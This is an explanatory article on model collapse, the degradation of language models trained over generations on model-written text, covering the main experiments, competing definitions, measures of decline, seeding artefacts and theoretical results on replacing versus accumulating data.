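# Resistance of language models to model collapse from synthetic or adversarial training data

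## What happens when a language model learns from text that models wrote?

Model collapse is the degradation that can occur when developers train a generative model on the output of earlier models, including its own predecessors. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) introduced the term in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, a *Nature* paper that had circulated as a preprint since 2023. They studied sequences of models, each trained on the previous one's output, and reported that such models first lose the rare parts of human language and later much of the rest. Researchers have argued about the finding ever since, partly because they define collapse in different ways. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) count eight definitions in the literature.

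### How a language model learns and writes

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position estimates how likely every token in its vocabulary is to come next. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these estimates, p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) and so on, where each factor depends on all the earlier tokens. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its estimates, to give more probability to the tokens that actually came next in the training text. Developers first train the model on a very large, general body of text (pretraining). They can then train it further on a smaller, more specialised collection (fine-tuning). Many experiments on collapse use fine-tuning because it takes far less computation.

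A language model writes by sampling, which means drawing a token from its estimated probabilities, appending it to the text, and repeating. A setting called temperature, τ, reshapes the probabilities before each draw by raising them to the power 1/τ and rescaling them to sum to one. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, and lower temperatures shift probability from unlikely tokens to likely ones. For example, if only two continuations are possible, with probabilities of 90% and 10%, a temperature of 0.3 makes the rarer one come up about once in 1,500 draws instead of once in ten. Low temperature produces tidy text but removes most of the tail, which is the rare words, facts and styles in human writing.

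The usual measure of a model is its test loss, the average prediction error on human text excluded from its training data. The error for each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that followed. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 34 corresponds to a loss of about 3.5 and means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. Lower loss and perplexity are better, but an average over all tokens can hide worse predictions of rare ones.

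Synthetic data is training text written by a model rather than by people. Some of it enters training sets by accident, because the web now contains a good deal of it. Developers add much of it deliberately, because the pool of unused human text is shrinking (Xie and Hu, 2026, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*) and site owners have begun to block crawlers. Web pages also contain little explicit step-by-step reasoning, so laboratories have stronger models write it.

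*It's All Training* (2026) describes models trained only on synthetic text, almost 80 billion tokens of exercises, answers and reasoning that the company PleIAs and several universities generated from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. Their 600-million-parameter model beat two models of identical design, one trained on Wikipedia itself and the other on educational PDFs, by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests and by 11 to 14 on open-ended ones, even after those two had received extra training in the answer format. Prompting a single large model with rotating instructions produced a narrow range of phrasings, so the team had to deliberately vary the type, difficulty, language and style of its queries. The experiment covered only one round of synthetic text, all of it based on real articles, and did not test what happens when the output of that round is used to produce the next.

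### One round of the loop, and what becomes of the old data

Recursive training is a sequence of such rounds. An experiment by Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, shows the steps in a clean form:

1. Train a small language model from scratch on an original dataset. They used TinyStories, 470 million tokens of simple children's stories.
2. Sample a new dataset of the same size from the trained model.
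3. Combine the new dataset with the old data according to a fixed rule.
4. Train a freshly initialised model on the result, and return to step 2.

Each pass through this loop is a generation. TinyStories is an odd choice of "real" data because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote it, but the experiment measures drift from the starting text, regardless of who wrote it. TinyStories is useful because models with only a few million parameters can learn to write coherent stories from it, so repeated pretraining takes little compute.

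Studies differ most in step 3. Under *replacement*, the first model trains on the original human text, and each later model trains only on the newest synthetic data. Under *accumulation*, each model trains on the original human text plus all the synthetic data generated so far. If every batch is the same size, the fifth model trains on five batches, one of which is human. The human share has fallen to 20% by then and keeps falling, but the amount of human text stays the same.

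With accumulation, the training set keeps growing, and so does the compute needed to train on it. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) therefore added a compromise in *Collapse or Thrive?*, called *fixed-budget accumulation*. The pool grows as before, but each generation trains on a random sample of constant size drawn from it. The fifth model again trains on about 20% human text, but this is now a fifth of one batch, so the amount of human text per model falls along with its share.

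In these experiments, test loss climbed under replacement, stayed bounded under accumulation, and generally settled between the two under a fixed budget. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also found that loss under replacement rose faster at a sampling temperature of 0.3 than at 1.0.

### Why rare things go first

Rolling a die can illustrate the basic mechanism. Someone rolls a fair die ten times, then builds a new die whose faces come up in the proportions observed. The probability that a given face, say the four, never appears in the ten rolls is (5/6)^10, or about 16%. If that happens, the new die has zero probability of rolling a four, and so does every later die copied from it in this way. The chance that at least one of the six faces disappears in the first copy is about 73%.

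Under replacement, these losses accumulate because later copies can't restore a lost face, so the series ends with a die that always shows the same number. Shumailov and colleagues prove this for any finite set of outcomes when each generation copies the observed frequencies exactly, and show that an outcome's chance of being the last survivor equals its original probability. Their general set-up lets the next dataset mix the new model's output, the previous generation's data and the original data in shares α, β and γ that sum to one, but the proof covers only replacement, where β = γ = 0. Early copies of the article printed this condition as α = γ = 0, which Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2025) corrected in *Author Correction*.

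If each token in a corpus of M tokens is drawn independently, a word with probability 1/M will appear once on average, but about 37% of such corpora will not contain it at all. Common words last longer but eventually vanish too. In *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) calculated that the number of generations before a word vanishes grows roughly in proportion to how often it occurred in the original corpus. Unlike a table of word frequencies, a real language model gives a little probability to continuations it never saw, so a lost phrase can in principle return, but phrases that no person would write can also enter the data.

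Shumailov and colleagues name three sources of error that compound from one generation to the next. They consider statistical approximation error the primary one. It arises because a finite sample leaves out some information, as the die illustrates, and it disappears as the sample grows towards infinity. Functional expressivity error arises when the model cannot represent the true distribution. For example, a single bell curve fitted to data with two separate humps will describe them badly even if the data are unlimited. Functional approximation error comes from the learning procedure, for instance from the training objective or from biases in stochastic gradient descent, the step-by-step method that adjusts the parameters.

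A more expressive model can counteract the noise in its training sample, or it can fit that noise closely and pass it on to the next model through the text it generates. This kind of theory therefore does not settle whether larger models resist collapse for longer.

The same paper divides the process into two stages. In early collapse, the model loses information about the tail of the distribution. In late collapse, it converges on a distribution that is very different from the original, often with much less variety. The early stage is easy to miss because a model can lose rare material while its average performance barely changes.

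### The OPT-125M experiment

For their language test, Shumailov and colleagues took OPT-125M, a 125-million-parameter model that Meta had pretrained, and fine-tuned it on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Fine-tuning lowered its perplexity on the collection from 115 to an average of 34. The resulting model, called model 0, was the only one in the main experiment to learn directly from the human-written articles.

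To produce data for the next generation, the researchers cut the human training text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64. The continuations formed a synthetic dataset as large as the original, WikiText-2, which a model that made no errors would have reproduced exactly. They fine-tuned model 1 on model 0's output, model 2 on model 1's, and so on up to model 9, and ran the whole sequence five times with different random seeds. They used the model that had done best on human validation text as the base for later generations, and they note that this may make the measured collapse milder than it would be in practice.

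Every generation received human-written prompts, which may have limited the narrowing, even though all the text to be learned was synthetic. However, the models wrote with a five-way beam search, which keeps the five most promising continuations at each step and returns the most probable result. Beam search favours typical text far more than plain sampling does, so some of the narrowing may come from it rather than from recursion itself.

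In the main variant, each model trained for five epochs, or passes through the data, with no human data retained. Performance got worse by, in the paper's wording, "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". This must be the increase in perplexity and not the perplexity itself, because the starting value was 34 and Shumailov and colleagues plot perplexities on an axis from 35 to 60. The later models would then have perplexities of roughly 54 to 62, still well below the 115 of the model before any fine-tuning. Schaeffer and colleagues read the preprint's charts differently. They describe a perplexity that rises at first, then falls back to a plateau 12.5% to 50% above model 0, whereas an increase of 20 to 28 points would be a rise of 59% to 82%. The models got worse in both accounts, but by different amounts, so the exact size of the effect deserves little weight.

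In the other variant, the experimenters included a random 10% of the data points from the original human-written articles in each new generation's training set, and they trained for ten epochs instead of five. Degradation was minor, and the chart's axis for these runs spans only 32 to 42. The human text is probably the main reason, but the comparison cannot isolate its effect because the two variants also differ in training length.

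Model 0 also scored the text that its descendants wrote, which provided a second kind of evidence besides perplexity on human text. Over the generations, more and more of that text became highly predictable to model 0, a sign that the models were losing the rarer parts of human text and their output was concentrating in the middle of the distribution. At the same time, the later models introduced errors of their own, which appeared as a long tail of very improbable passages that model 0 would practically never have produced.

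Successive models' responses to one prompt about medieval church towers in England show the change. Model 0 stayed on topic, writing about Perpendicular Revival architecture, but got its dates confused. Model 1 wrote about St Peter's Basilica, placing it in both Rome and Buenos Aires. The supplement to *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* adds the output of model 3, which repeats one false statement about the basilica almost word for word. Model 5 produced a list of languages, model 7 an invented newspaper interview, and model 9 a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The decline is uneven, since the interview reads more fluently than the list of languages, and responses to a single prompt are weak evidence about a whole model.

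Nearly all text generators are prone to repetition, which made it an obvious possible cause of the damage. Shumailov and colleagues reran the experiment with a penalty on repeated phrases. The models then produced worse continuations to avoid repetition, and perplexity doubled compared with the original runs, so repetition alone does not explain the damage.

The experiment shows that nine rounds of fine-tuning under replacement can harm a small model. It did not produce the complete collapse seen in the die example, and the paper notes that the models still learned part of the task from synthetic text. The paper asserts that larger models trained from scratch would show the same effect, but cites cost as the reason for not testing this.

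### Neighbouring terms

In mode collapse, a generative model fails to produce whole kinds of examples that its training data contains. This can happen in a single training run on human data. Model collapse builds up over generations of models and can begin with losses too small to remove a whole kind of example. However, Schaeffer and colleagues found that some papers count vanished modes as a form of model collapse.

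Catastrophic forgetting happens when training on a new task overwrites skills a model learned earlier. In model collapse, the task stays the same but the training data drift because models wrote them. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) defines forgetting broadly enough to cover both.

In data poisoning, an attacker inserts crafted examples into the training set to degrade the model or plant a hidden behaviour. Model collapse, as Xie and Hu stress, can happen without anyone intending it, because ordinary sampling and fitting errors are enough to cause it. An attacker who controls some of the synthetic text could still add to those errors.

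## What counts as collapse, and how is it measured?

Schaeffer and colleagues annotated 28 papers by hand and found eight definitions of collapse. The definitions describe different outcomes, and an experiment can produce some of them without the others. Many of the papers gave no explicit definition, even though the annotators accepted either a formula or a precise description in words. Some papers changed definitions partway through.

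Definitions of collapse fall into three groups, based on test loss, the shape of the distribution the model has learned, and how much a model gains from additional data. Theoretical papers treat test loss as an average over all real text, E[ℓ(f_t(x))], where f_t is the model of generation t and ℓ is its loss on a real example x.

| Family | Definition | Collapse has occurred when |
|---|---|---|
| Test loss | Catastrophic increase | test loss gets much worse, and quickly (papers often leave "much" undefined) |
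| Test loss | Any increase | test loss is at all higher than it would be with real data alone |
| Test loss | Divergence | test loss grows without limit over the generations |
| Shape | Vanishing variance | the variety of the output shrinks towards zero |
| Shape | Lost or merged modes | whole kinds of example disappear or blur into each other |
| Shape | Lost tail | rare examples disappear while common ones survive |
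| Shape | Invented data | models produce material that has no place in the real distribution |
| Scaling | Changed scaling law | loss no longer falls with more data at the rate seen with real data |

These are very different standards. A model that is 1% worse has collapsed if any increase counts, while a model whose loss triples and then stays there has not collapsed if only divergence counts. Divergence concerns infinitely many generations, so a ten-generation experiment can suggest it but only a proof can establish it. The scaling definition needs a different kind of experiment, in which researchers vary the amount of training data and compare the resulting curves. Xie and Hu report that these curves tend to flatten or bend when models train on their own output.

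### One result, two verdicts

Whether the OPT-125M experiment shows collapse depends on the definition. Schaeffer and colleagues see a plateau in its perplexity, which is collapse if any increase counts but not if the loss has to diverge. They see no loss of modes or of the tail, but they accept that the improbable passages written by later models meet the definition based on invented data. Their conclusion about the tail is disputable, because the models' output became more predictable to model 0 over the generations.

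Two groups drew opposite conclusions from the same chart. Alemohammad and colleagues (2023) trained StyleGAN2, an image generator, on photographs of faces and added each generation's synthetic images to the training data. They tracked the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower the more closely they match. As Schaeffer and colleagues recount, the distance doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. Alemohammad and colleagues called this collapse, implicitly treating any increase as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who count only divergence as collapse, did not dispute the numbers but replied that a plateau fits better with the view that accumulating data avoids collapse rather than merely delaying it.

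Different definitions of collapse refer to different changes, even in a model simple enough to solve exactly. Suppose someone fits a bell curve to n data points, draws n new points from the fitted curve, fits again, and repeats. Shumailov and colleagues proved that the expected squared distance between the fitted curve and the true one grows without limit. In one dimension, the squared distance is (μ_t − μ_0)² + (σ_t − σ_0)², the squared shift in the mean plus the squared change in spread. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the growth comes from the first term, because the mean wanders away from its true value. The spread also shrinks towards zero, so the tails vanish, but this can add only a limited amount to the distance.

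The average over many runs can also describe any single run poorly. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) analyses a version of this loop in which the mean is known and each round estimates only the variance. After T generations, the expected squared error of the variance is [(1 + 2/n)^T − 1]σ⁴, which goes to infinity as T grows, while the probability that the variance has shrunk below any given level goes to one. With ten points per generation and twenty generations, the expected squared error is about 37σ⁴, but a typical run keeps only about an eighth of the original variance. A few runs with enormous variance account for the average. A laboratory that trains a single sequence of models would most likely see its output narrow.

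Some researchers assess different kinds of decline separately instead of giving a single verdict on collapse. *Learning by Surprise* (Gambetta, Gezici and colleagues, 2024) defines collapse for each quality of the text, such as its entropy, as a deviation from human text that grows over many generations. Schaeffer and colleagues similarly propose a profile of the different ways in which models get worse, though the value of such a profile depends on the quality of its measures.

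### Measures of fit

The standard measure is perplexity on human text,

PPL = exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln p(x_t | x_1 … x_{t−1})),

where x is a held-out text of N tokens. It registers a general loss of fit, whether the model has become too narrow, too random or simply wrong, but it cannot tell these apart. Because it is an average per token, models that split text into tokens differently have perplexities on different scales, so it is safer to compare each model's change from its own starting point.

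The starting point used for comparison also matters. The charts in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) include the released models, and perplexity drops sharply at the first round of fine-tuning. A later model can therefore be worse than the first fine-tuned model but better than the released one, as happened with OPT-125M. The choice of test text made less difference in *Richness Is Not Evenness* (Srivastava, 2026), which fine-tuned GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model, on its own output for nine generations, with each generation's data replacing the previous generation's. Perplexity ended 3.8 times higher on Jane Austen's *Persuasion* and 3.4 to 4.5 times higher on three other books.

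Researchers can also run the measure in reverse and let a fixed reference model score text y written by a later generation:

PPL_ref = exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln p_ref(y_t | y_1 … y_{t−1})).

Shumailov and colleagues used model 0 as the reference for scoring text. A low score indicates stereotyped text, and a high score indicates text that model 0 would hardly ever write. Scores can shift in both directions at once and cancel out in the mean, so the full distribution is more informative than the mean.

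This measure can also improve while the text gets worse. *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) tested eight base models of one to four billion parameters. In each generation, a fresh copy of the base model trained on 2,100 continuations written by its predecessor, and an outside model, GPT-2-large, scored the output. For IBM's Granite-3.3-2B, the score rose from 104 to 386 and then to 669 as the text turned into word salad. In the third generation it fell to 319. By then 93% of the samples contained long runs of brackets and other symbols, which are easy to predict, so judging by this score alone would have meant mistaking further decay for recovery.

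Tail loss is the average loss on rare material, E[ℓ(f_t(x)) | x ∈ Tail(P)], where P is the real distribution. Suppose that 2% of tokens are rare and the loss on them rises by 1.0, so the model gives them only 37% of their former probability. Average loss then rises by only 0.02 and perplexity by 2%. *SynthSentry* (2026), a paper on detecting synthetic text in training sets, argues for tail-sensitive measures on the basis of theoretical work in which synthetic data cuts off the tail rather than thinning the whole distribution evenly. But someone has to decide where the tail begins, and the estimates are noisy because they rely on few examples. The tail of web text also includes typing errors and garbled pages, which a model can lose without harm.

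### Measures of variety, content and skill

Token entropy measures how evenly a text uses its vocabulary. It is H = −Σ q_w ln q_w, where q_w is the share of token w in the text. Gambetta and colleagues divide this by the logarithm of the number of different tokens in the document, which makes the maximum 1. They repeatedly fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on documents that were half human prompt and half the model's own continuation. Normalised entropy fell by about 7.5% over ten generations, but not in a control trained on human documents. Because of the division, the measure can miss a shrinking vocabulary, since a text that uses 50 different tokens equally often scores 1, and so does a text that uses 500.

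Rényi entropies measure the variety of words in a text, with a parameter α that sets how much common words count relative to rare ones. The formula is H_α = (1/(1−α)) · log₂ Σ p_i^α, where p_i is the share of word i. At α = 0, the entropy is the logarithm of the number of different words. As α approaches 1, it becomes ordinary entropy. Higher values give common words more weight, and as α approaches infinity only the most frequent word matters. After nine generations at temperature 1, Srivastava's GPT-2 used 24% fewer different words in 13,000 words of output, yet its entropy at α = 2 had risen by 0.91 bits. In longer samples, the share of the word "the" had fallen from 4.9% to 1.8%. The model had lost rare words but used the remaining ones more evenly, which is why its entropy fell at α = 0 even though it rose at α = 2.

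Entropy can also describe the model's next-token probabilities, which need not follow the entropy of the finished text. Srivastava ran Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 200 fixed contexts at a temperature of 0.1. The typical entropy within a context was only about 0.14 bits at α = 2, but the distribution averaged over all contexts had an entropy of 5.65 bits, because different contexts call for different words.

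Gambetta and colleagues measure the concentration of next-token predictions with the Gini coefficient, familiar from statistics on income inequality:

G = Σ_i Σ_k |q_i − q_k| / (2m · Σ_i q_i),

where the q's are the probabilities of the m = 100 likeliest tokens. It is zero if all of them are equally likely and close to one if a single token has nearly all the probability. They also count the predictions in which one token has more than 99%. Both measures rose over the ten generations. They detect overconfidence directly, but confidence is sometimes justified, because some sentences have only one sensible continuation.

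Distinct-n is the number of different n-word sequences in a text divided by the total number of n-word sequences. It detects stock phrases well but doesn't detect nonsense. Granite's text had degenerated into symbols by the third generation, yet 99.6% of its four-word sequences were still unique because every sample was a different jumble. Distinct-n also tends to fall as a text gets longer, because phrases have more chances to recur, so comparisons need texts of equal length. Even then, it can miss damage. In Srivastava's run at temperature 1, distinct-2 and distinct-3 changed by less than 0.03 while perplexity nearly quadrupled.

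Self-BLEU compares the samples with one another. For a set S of m texts, it is

Self-BLEU = (1/m) · Σ BLEU(s_i, S without s_i).

BLEU, a score from machine translation, is the geometric mean of the fractions of a text's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in the reference texts, with a penalty if the text is too short. Self-BLEU is high when samples resemble each other, so it is useful for finding templates, but it misses ideas that recur in different words. It also depends on how researchers divide the output. When Srivastava split the output at line breaks, Self-BLEU changed in no consistent direction across five random seeds, but with blocks of 50 tokens it fell in all five.

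An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the content of a text, and texts with similar content have embeddings that point in similar directions. Liu and Han average the embeddings of each generation's texts and compute the drift 1 − cos(c_g, c_0), where c_g and c_0 are the averages for generation g and the starting generation. After three generations, the drift was 0.179 for Granite and 0.0025 for StableLM-2-1.6B, so it detected the incoherence that phrase counts had missed. But drift can miss a loss of diversity, because the average can stay the same while the texts become more alike. The measure is also noisy. Two runs of SmolLM2-1.7B with identical settings and seeds ended at 0.018 and 0.024.

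Heaps' law is the empirical rule that a text of N words contains about V(N) = k · N^β distinct words. The exponent β is below one because new words appear less and less often as a text gets longer, and a lower β means that they become rare sooner. Srivastava counted distinct words at several sample lengths instead of fitting this curve, and the counts show why measuring at a single length can mislead. In samples of up to 1,000 words, the ninth-generation model used more distinct words than the original in every seed. At 13,000 words it used 24% fewer, and in the longest samples, of roughly 50,000 to 70,000 words, it used 43% fewer. Gibberish can also raise the count. After training on text sampled at a temperature of 1.25, the model used 172% more distinct words than at the start, but its perplexity on human text was 45 times higher.

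Task accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly. Gambetta and colleagues measured it with HellaSwag, a test in which the model must assign the highest probability to the sensible one of four possible endings to a passage. Over ten generations, accuracy fell by 23% of its initial value when the training documents were a mixture of Wikipedia, news and scientific abstracts, but by only 1.7% when they were all scientific abstracts. Accuracy is easy to interpret and does not depend on how a model splits text into tokens, but it is a coarse measure. Because HellaSwag only requires ranking given endings, a model can keep its score while the text it generates becomes less varied. A score near the 25% expected from guessing also has little room to fall.

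### Turning a measure into a score for resistance

To compare models' resistance, researchers have to reduce each model's curve over several generations to a single number. One option is the onset generation g*, the first at which the measure crosses a threshold. Srivastava treats a run as degraded once perplexity on human text has doubled. In five runs of Pythia-160m, a small research model, the final perplexity was 1.84, 1.93, 1.94, 2.07 and 2.09 times the initial one, so two runs counted as degraded. All five would have counted as degraded at a threshold of 1.8, and none at 2.1.

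The number of generations before onset is also uninformative if most of the damage comes at once. *Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control* (2026) contains perplexity values read off the charts of Shumailov and colleagues. The values rise sharply within one generation and then level off, both with and without 10% human data. A low threshold would therefore give both variants the same onset, although the plateau is much lower with human data.

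Another score is the tolerated share, the largest proportion λ of synthetic data at which the measure stays within its threshold after a fixed number of generations. Xie and Hu note that the safe limit depends on the task. It also depends on whether the share refers to tokens within each document or to whole documents. Gambetta and colleagues varied the length of the human prompt in documents of 128 tokens, so that 25%, 50% or 75% of the tokens were synthetic, and found more damage at higher shares. Every document still began with human words, unlike in a training set where half the documents are entirely synthetic, so a limit found in one setting does not apply to the other.

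The slope of degradation can be expressed as s = (1/G) · ln(PPL_G / PPL_0), where G is the number of generations. Unlike a simple count, it reflects the size of the change, but it assumes a steady rate. In Liu and Han's run of StableLM-2-1.6B with a separate random seed for each text, GPT-2-large's perplexity on the output went from 94 to 116, 132, 145, 149 and 147 over five generations. It rose 23% in the first generation and almost not at all over the last two, for an average of 9% per generation. A ranking of models by slope may therefore change with the length of the experiment.

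The fourth score is the gap to a control, D_g = M_g(synthetic) − M_g(human), where M_g is the chosen measure in generation g and the control is a model trained for equally long on human text. The control is necessary because fine-tuning narrows a model even without synthetic data. When Srivastava fine-tuned a model on human text, its perplexity on other human text fell to 0.60 times the initial value, a clear improvement. But the number of different words in 13,000 words of output fell by about 36%, which would look like collapse if vocabulary were the only measure.

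A fair control needs more than equal training time. In the experiments by Gambetta and colleagues, the human control drew new documents from a pool of 15,000 in every round, while the synthetic runs used the same 1,000 prompts throughout. Some of the gap may come from this repetition, and Gambetta and colleagues observe that repeated fine-tuning on the same human text can produce effects similar to collapse. Even so, a gap to a control is better evidence about synthetic data than the other three scores, because using those scores means attributing all of the change to synthetic data.

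### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, two models start with the same losses on a test text of 1,000 tokens, 950 common and 50 rare. After five generations, model A has become slightly worse at common tokens, and model B has become much worse at rare ones.

| | Loss on common tokens | Loss on rare tokens | Average loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models at the start | 3.0 | 8.0 | 3.250 | 25.8 |
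| Model A after five generations | 3.1 | 8.0 | 3.345 | 28.4 |
| Model B after five generations | 3.0 | 9.0 | 3.300 | 27.1 |

Perplexity rises by 10% for A and 5% for B, so B appears more resistant. Loss on rare tokens gives the opposite ranking, because A predicts them as well as before while B gives them little more than a third of their former probability. If the threshold for collapse were an 8% rise in perplexity, only A would count as collapsed. But if rare tokens made up more than about 9% of the test text, B would have the higher perplexity too.

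### What can distort a comparison

A study can find shrinking vocabulary when models generate their successors' training text at low temperature and growing vocabulary when they do so at high temperature, although the models get worse in both cases. Srivastava varied this temperature but measured all models in the same way, which separates its effect on training from its effect on the measurement. After nine generations at a temperature of 0.7, GPT-2 had lost 95% of its word types, and its perplexity on human text was 11.6 times higher. At 1.0, it had lost 43%, and perplexity was 3.8 times higher. At 1.5, it used 248% more word types, and perplexity was 110 times higher.

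An easily overlooked sampling setting can reverse the measured change in entropy. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct has a default penalty on repeated tokens, which Srivastava's program applied automatically. In runs that sampled only from the most likely tokens that together held 80% of the probability, entropy at α = 2 rose by 0.47 bits with the penalty and fell by 1.18 bits without it. Two models with different defaults could therefore appear to differ in resistance when only their sampling settings differ.

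Gerstgrasser and colleagues acknowledge that a model gets more parameter updates per epoch when synthetic data is added to earlier data than when it replaces that data. They repeated the experiment with a fifth of TinyStories and with one or three epochs, and the overall pattern did not change, so training length is an unlikely explanation for their result. In Srivastava's comparison, the run that mixed 10% human text into each generation did best of four, with perplexity only 1.6 times its initial value, but it also trained for more steps, so the reason for its advantage is less clear.

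Studies also differ in whether each generation starts from a new copy of the original model. In *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity* (2023), each of the six generations starts from a new copy of OPT-350M and trains on the same number of samples, whereas Gambetta and colleagues keep fine-tuning the previous model. Liu and Han tried both methods on StableLM-2-1.6B and got nearly identical results after three generations, but they tested only one model in a single run.

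One run per model is not enough to show whether a difference between models is larger than the random variation between runs. Four OPT-125M runs with different seeds in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* followed similar paths, but in the Pythia runs, whether a model counted as degraded depended on the seed. Liu and Han found that rerunning an experiment with the same seed changed the share of unique four-word sequences by up to 0.017, and that moving the experiment to another computer cluster changed the share by up to 0.07.

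Liu and Han traced one form of very rapid collapse to reused random seeds in sampling. They used vLLM, a program for running language models. To choose each token, vLLM draws a random number q_v from an exponential distribution for every token v in the vocabulary and outputs the token with the highest ratio p_v / q_v, where p_v is the model's probability for v. For a single text, this reproduces the model's probabilities exactly. But the draws depend on a seed, and if a researcher sets one seed for a whole batch, all texts in it receive the same draws at the same positions. A token with a very small q_v is then chosen in many unrelated texts.

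A token with probability p and draw x is chosen with probability exp(−x(1−p)/p), which averages to p over all possible draws. If the token has a probability of 5% and its draw is at the 5th percentile, its chance of being chosen is about 38%. The next model therefore learns from text in which that token is far too common. If that model then writes with the same seed, the token gets the same low draw and starts from a higher probability.

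Liu and Han separated the two ingredients by testing four seeding rules. For StableLM-2-1.6B, the share of unique four-word sequences started at 0.98 or above and stood at the following values after three generations:

| | Seeds repeat in every generation | Seeds change in every generation |
|---|---|---|
| One seed for the whole batch | 0.152 | 0.955 |
| A separate seed for each text | 0.998 | 0.999 |

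Only the combination of shared and repeated seeds caused the rapid loss. It reduced seven models from five families to between 0.045 and 0.38, while all seven stayed at 0.98 or higher with separate seeds. The models themselves were also damaged. When the third-generation StableLM model from the worst case generated text with separate seeds, 46% of its texts still contained the phrase that had become dominant. Repeated seeds made no noticeable difference over six generations in the two models tested at a temperature of 0.7.

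Even with correct seeding, five of the eight models drifted slowly, and Granite and two Qwen models became incoherent within three generations. Most conditions had only one run, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference between 0.15 and 0.999 is far larger than the variation between reruns.

Replayed random draws also affect at least one published study. The sampling program that Kazdan and colleagues used for *Collapse or Thrive?* sends 64 identical empty prompts at a time with a single seed. In one generation of their released Gemma-2-27B data, three quarters of the entries are texts that occur 54 to 60 times each. Liu and Han do not claim to know how much this influenced the results, and they did not audit other published experiments. The OPT-125M experiment used beam search, which draws no random numbers, so replayed draws cannot explain the damage there.

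## How much human data does it take to prevent collapse?

The amount of human data needed depends mainly on whether new synthetic data replaces the old data or is added to it. Even a large initial supply of human text cannot prevent collapse if the old data is replaced, but if data accumulates, the original text can keep the error bounded even as its share falls towards zero. The proofs of both results use models simple enough to solve on paper, and the language-model experiments that test them run for about four to fifty generations.

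### A bell curve fitted to its own samples

The bell-curve loop described earlier shows how quickly replacement causes damage. Let μ₀ and σ² be the true mean and variance, and n the number of points in each generation. Kazdan and colleagues use the unbiased variance estimate, which divides the sum of squared deviations by n − 1 and is correct on average.

The average of n points misses the mean of the curve that produced them by a random amount with variance σ_t²/n, where σ_t² is that curve's variance. Each new fit adds another miss to the earlier ones. The misses are uncorrelated, so their variances add up, and because the variance estimate is unbiased, σ_t² still averages σ² over many runs. After t fits, the expected squared error of the mean is therefore

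E[(μ_t − μ₀)²] = t · σ²/n.

With n = 100, the total is 0.01σ² after the first fit and 1.0σ² after the hundredth. Only the first fit uses human data. If that fit were perfect, the total would be (t − 1)σ²/n, so even unlimited human data at the start would delay this growth by only one generation.

The variance behaves differently because each fit multiplies it by a random factor. The factors average 1, but gains and losses of equal size do not cancel in a product. A rise of 10% followed by a fall of 10% leaves 99%. The logarithm of the factor averages about −1/(n − 1), so in a typical run

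σ_t² ≈ σ² · exp(−t/(n − 1)).

With 100 points per generation, a variance of about 0.36σ² remains after 100 generations and 0.00004σ² after 1,000. Individual runs differ a lot. After 100 generations, about two thirds have a variance between 0.09σ² and 1.5σ².

The expected squared error grows without limit, yet almost every run settles on a point. The distance the mean moves in each generation is proportional to the current spread, so the mean slows as the spread shrinks and settles at a wrong value. For large n, half of all runs settle within about 0.8σ of the true mean. The expected squared error keeps growing because of the few runs with enormous variance mentioned earlier. In those runs the mean moves so far that the average squared error across all runs rises by σ²/n in every generation.

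### Why keeping the old data bounds the error

Gerstgrasser and colleagues show the effect of accumulation in linear regression, building on a proof by Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe (2024). Each example has an input x with d features and a label y = x · w* + noise, where w* holds the true coefficients and the noise has variance σ². The first model estimates w* from T examples. It then labels the same inputs, with fresh noise of the same variance, and the next model learns from these labels.

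Under replacement, each model inherits its predecessor's error in full and adds its own. For standard normal inputs and T ≥ d + 2, Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe found that the test error, measured as the excess over unavoidable noise, grows in proportion to the number of generations g:

E_replace(g) = g · σ²d/(T − d − 1).

Under accumulation, the model of generation i trains on i batches, and only one of them contains the newest noise. That noise therefore shifts the coefficients by only 1/i as much as it would under replacement. Later batches reproduce the shift in the same proportion, neither enlarging nor removing it. Squared errors depend on the square of the shift, so

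E_accumulate(g) = (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/g²) · σ²d/(T − d − 1),

and this sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645.

The accumulating model also has more training data, which could explain its advantage. Gerstgrasser and colleagues therefore consider a third case in which old data disappears, but the synthetic set grows so that generation g trains on g · T examples. The error then grows as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/g, which is slow but has no limit. In units of the one-generation error, the three cases compare as follows:

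| Generations | Replacement | Replacement with growing synthetic sets | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |
| Limit | none | none | 1.645 |

The error under accumulation never falls below its starting value, because every later batch repeats the first model's errors. The original data stops errors from piling up, but the later batches add no new information about the world.

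The bell curve gives nearly the same result. Kazdan and colleagues proved that under accumulation, with n points per generation, the expected variance approaches σ² · sin(π/√n)/(π/√n) and the expected squared error of the mean approaches σ² minus that value. For n = 100, the variance settles at about 0.98σ² and the error at about 0.016σ². Under replacement, the error reaches 1.0σ² after 100 generations. With accumulation and n = 10, about 84% of the variance remains.

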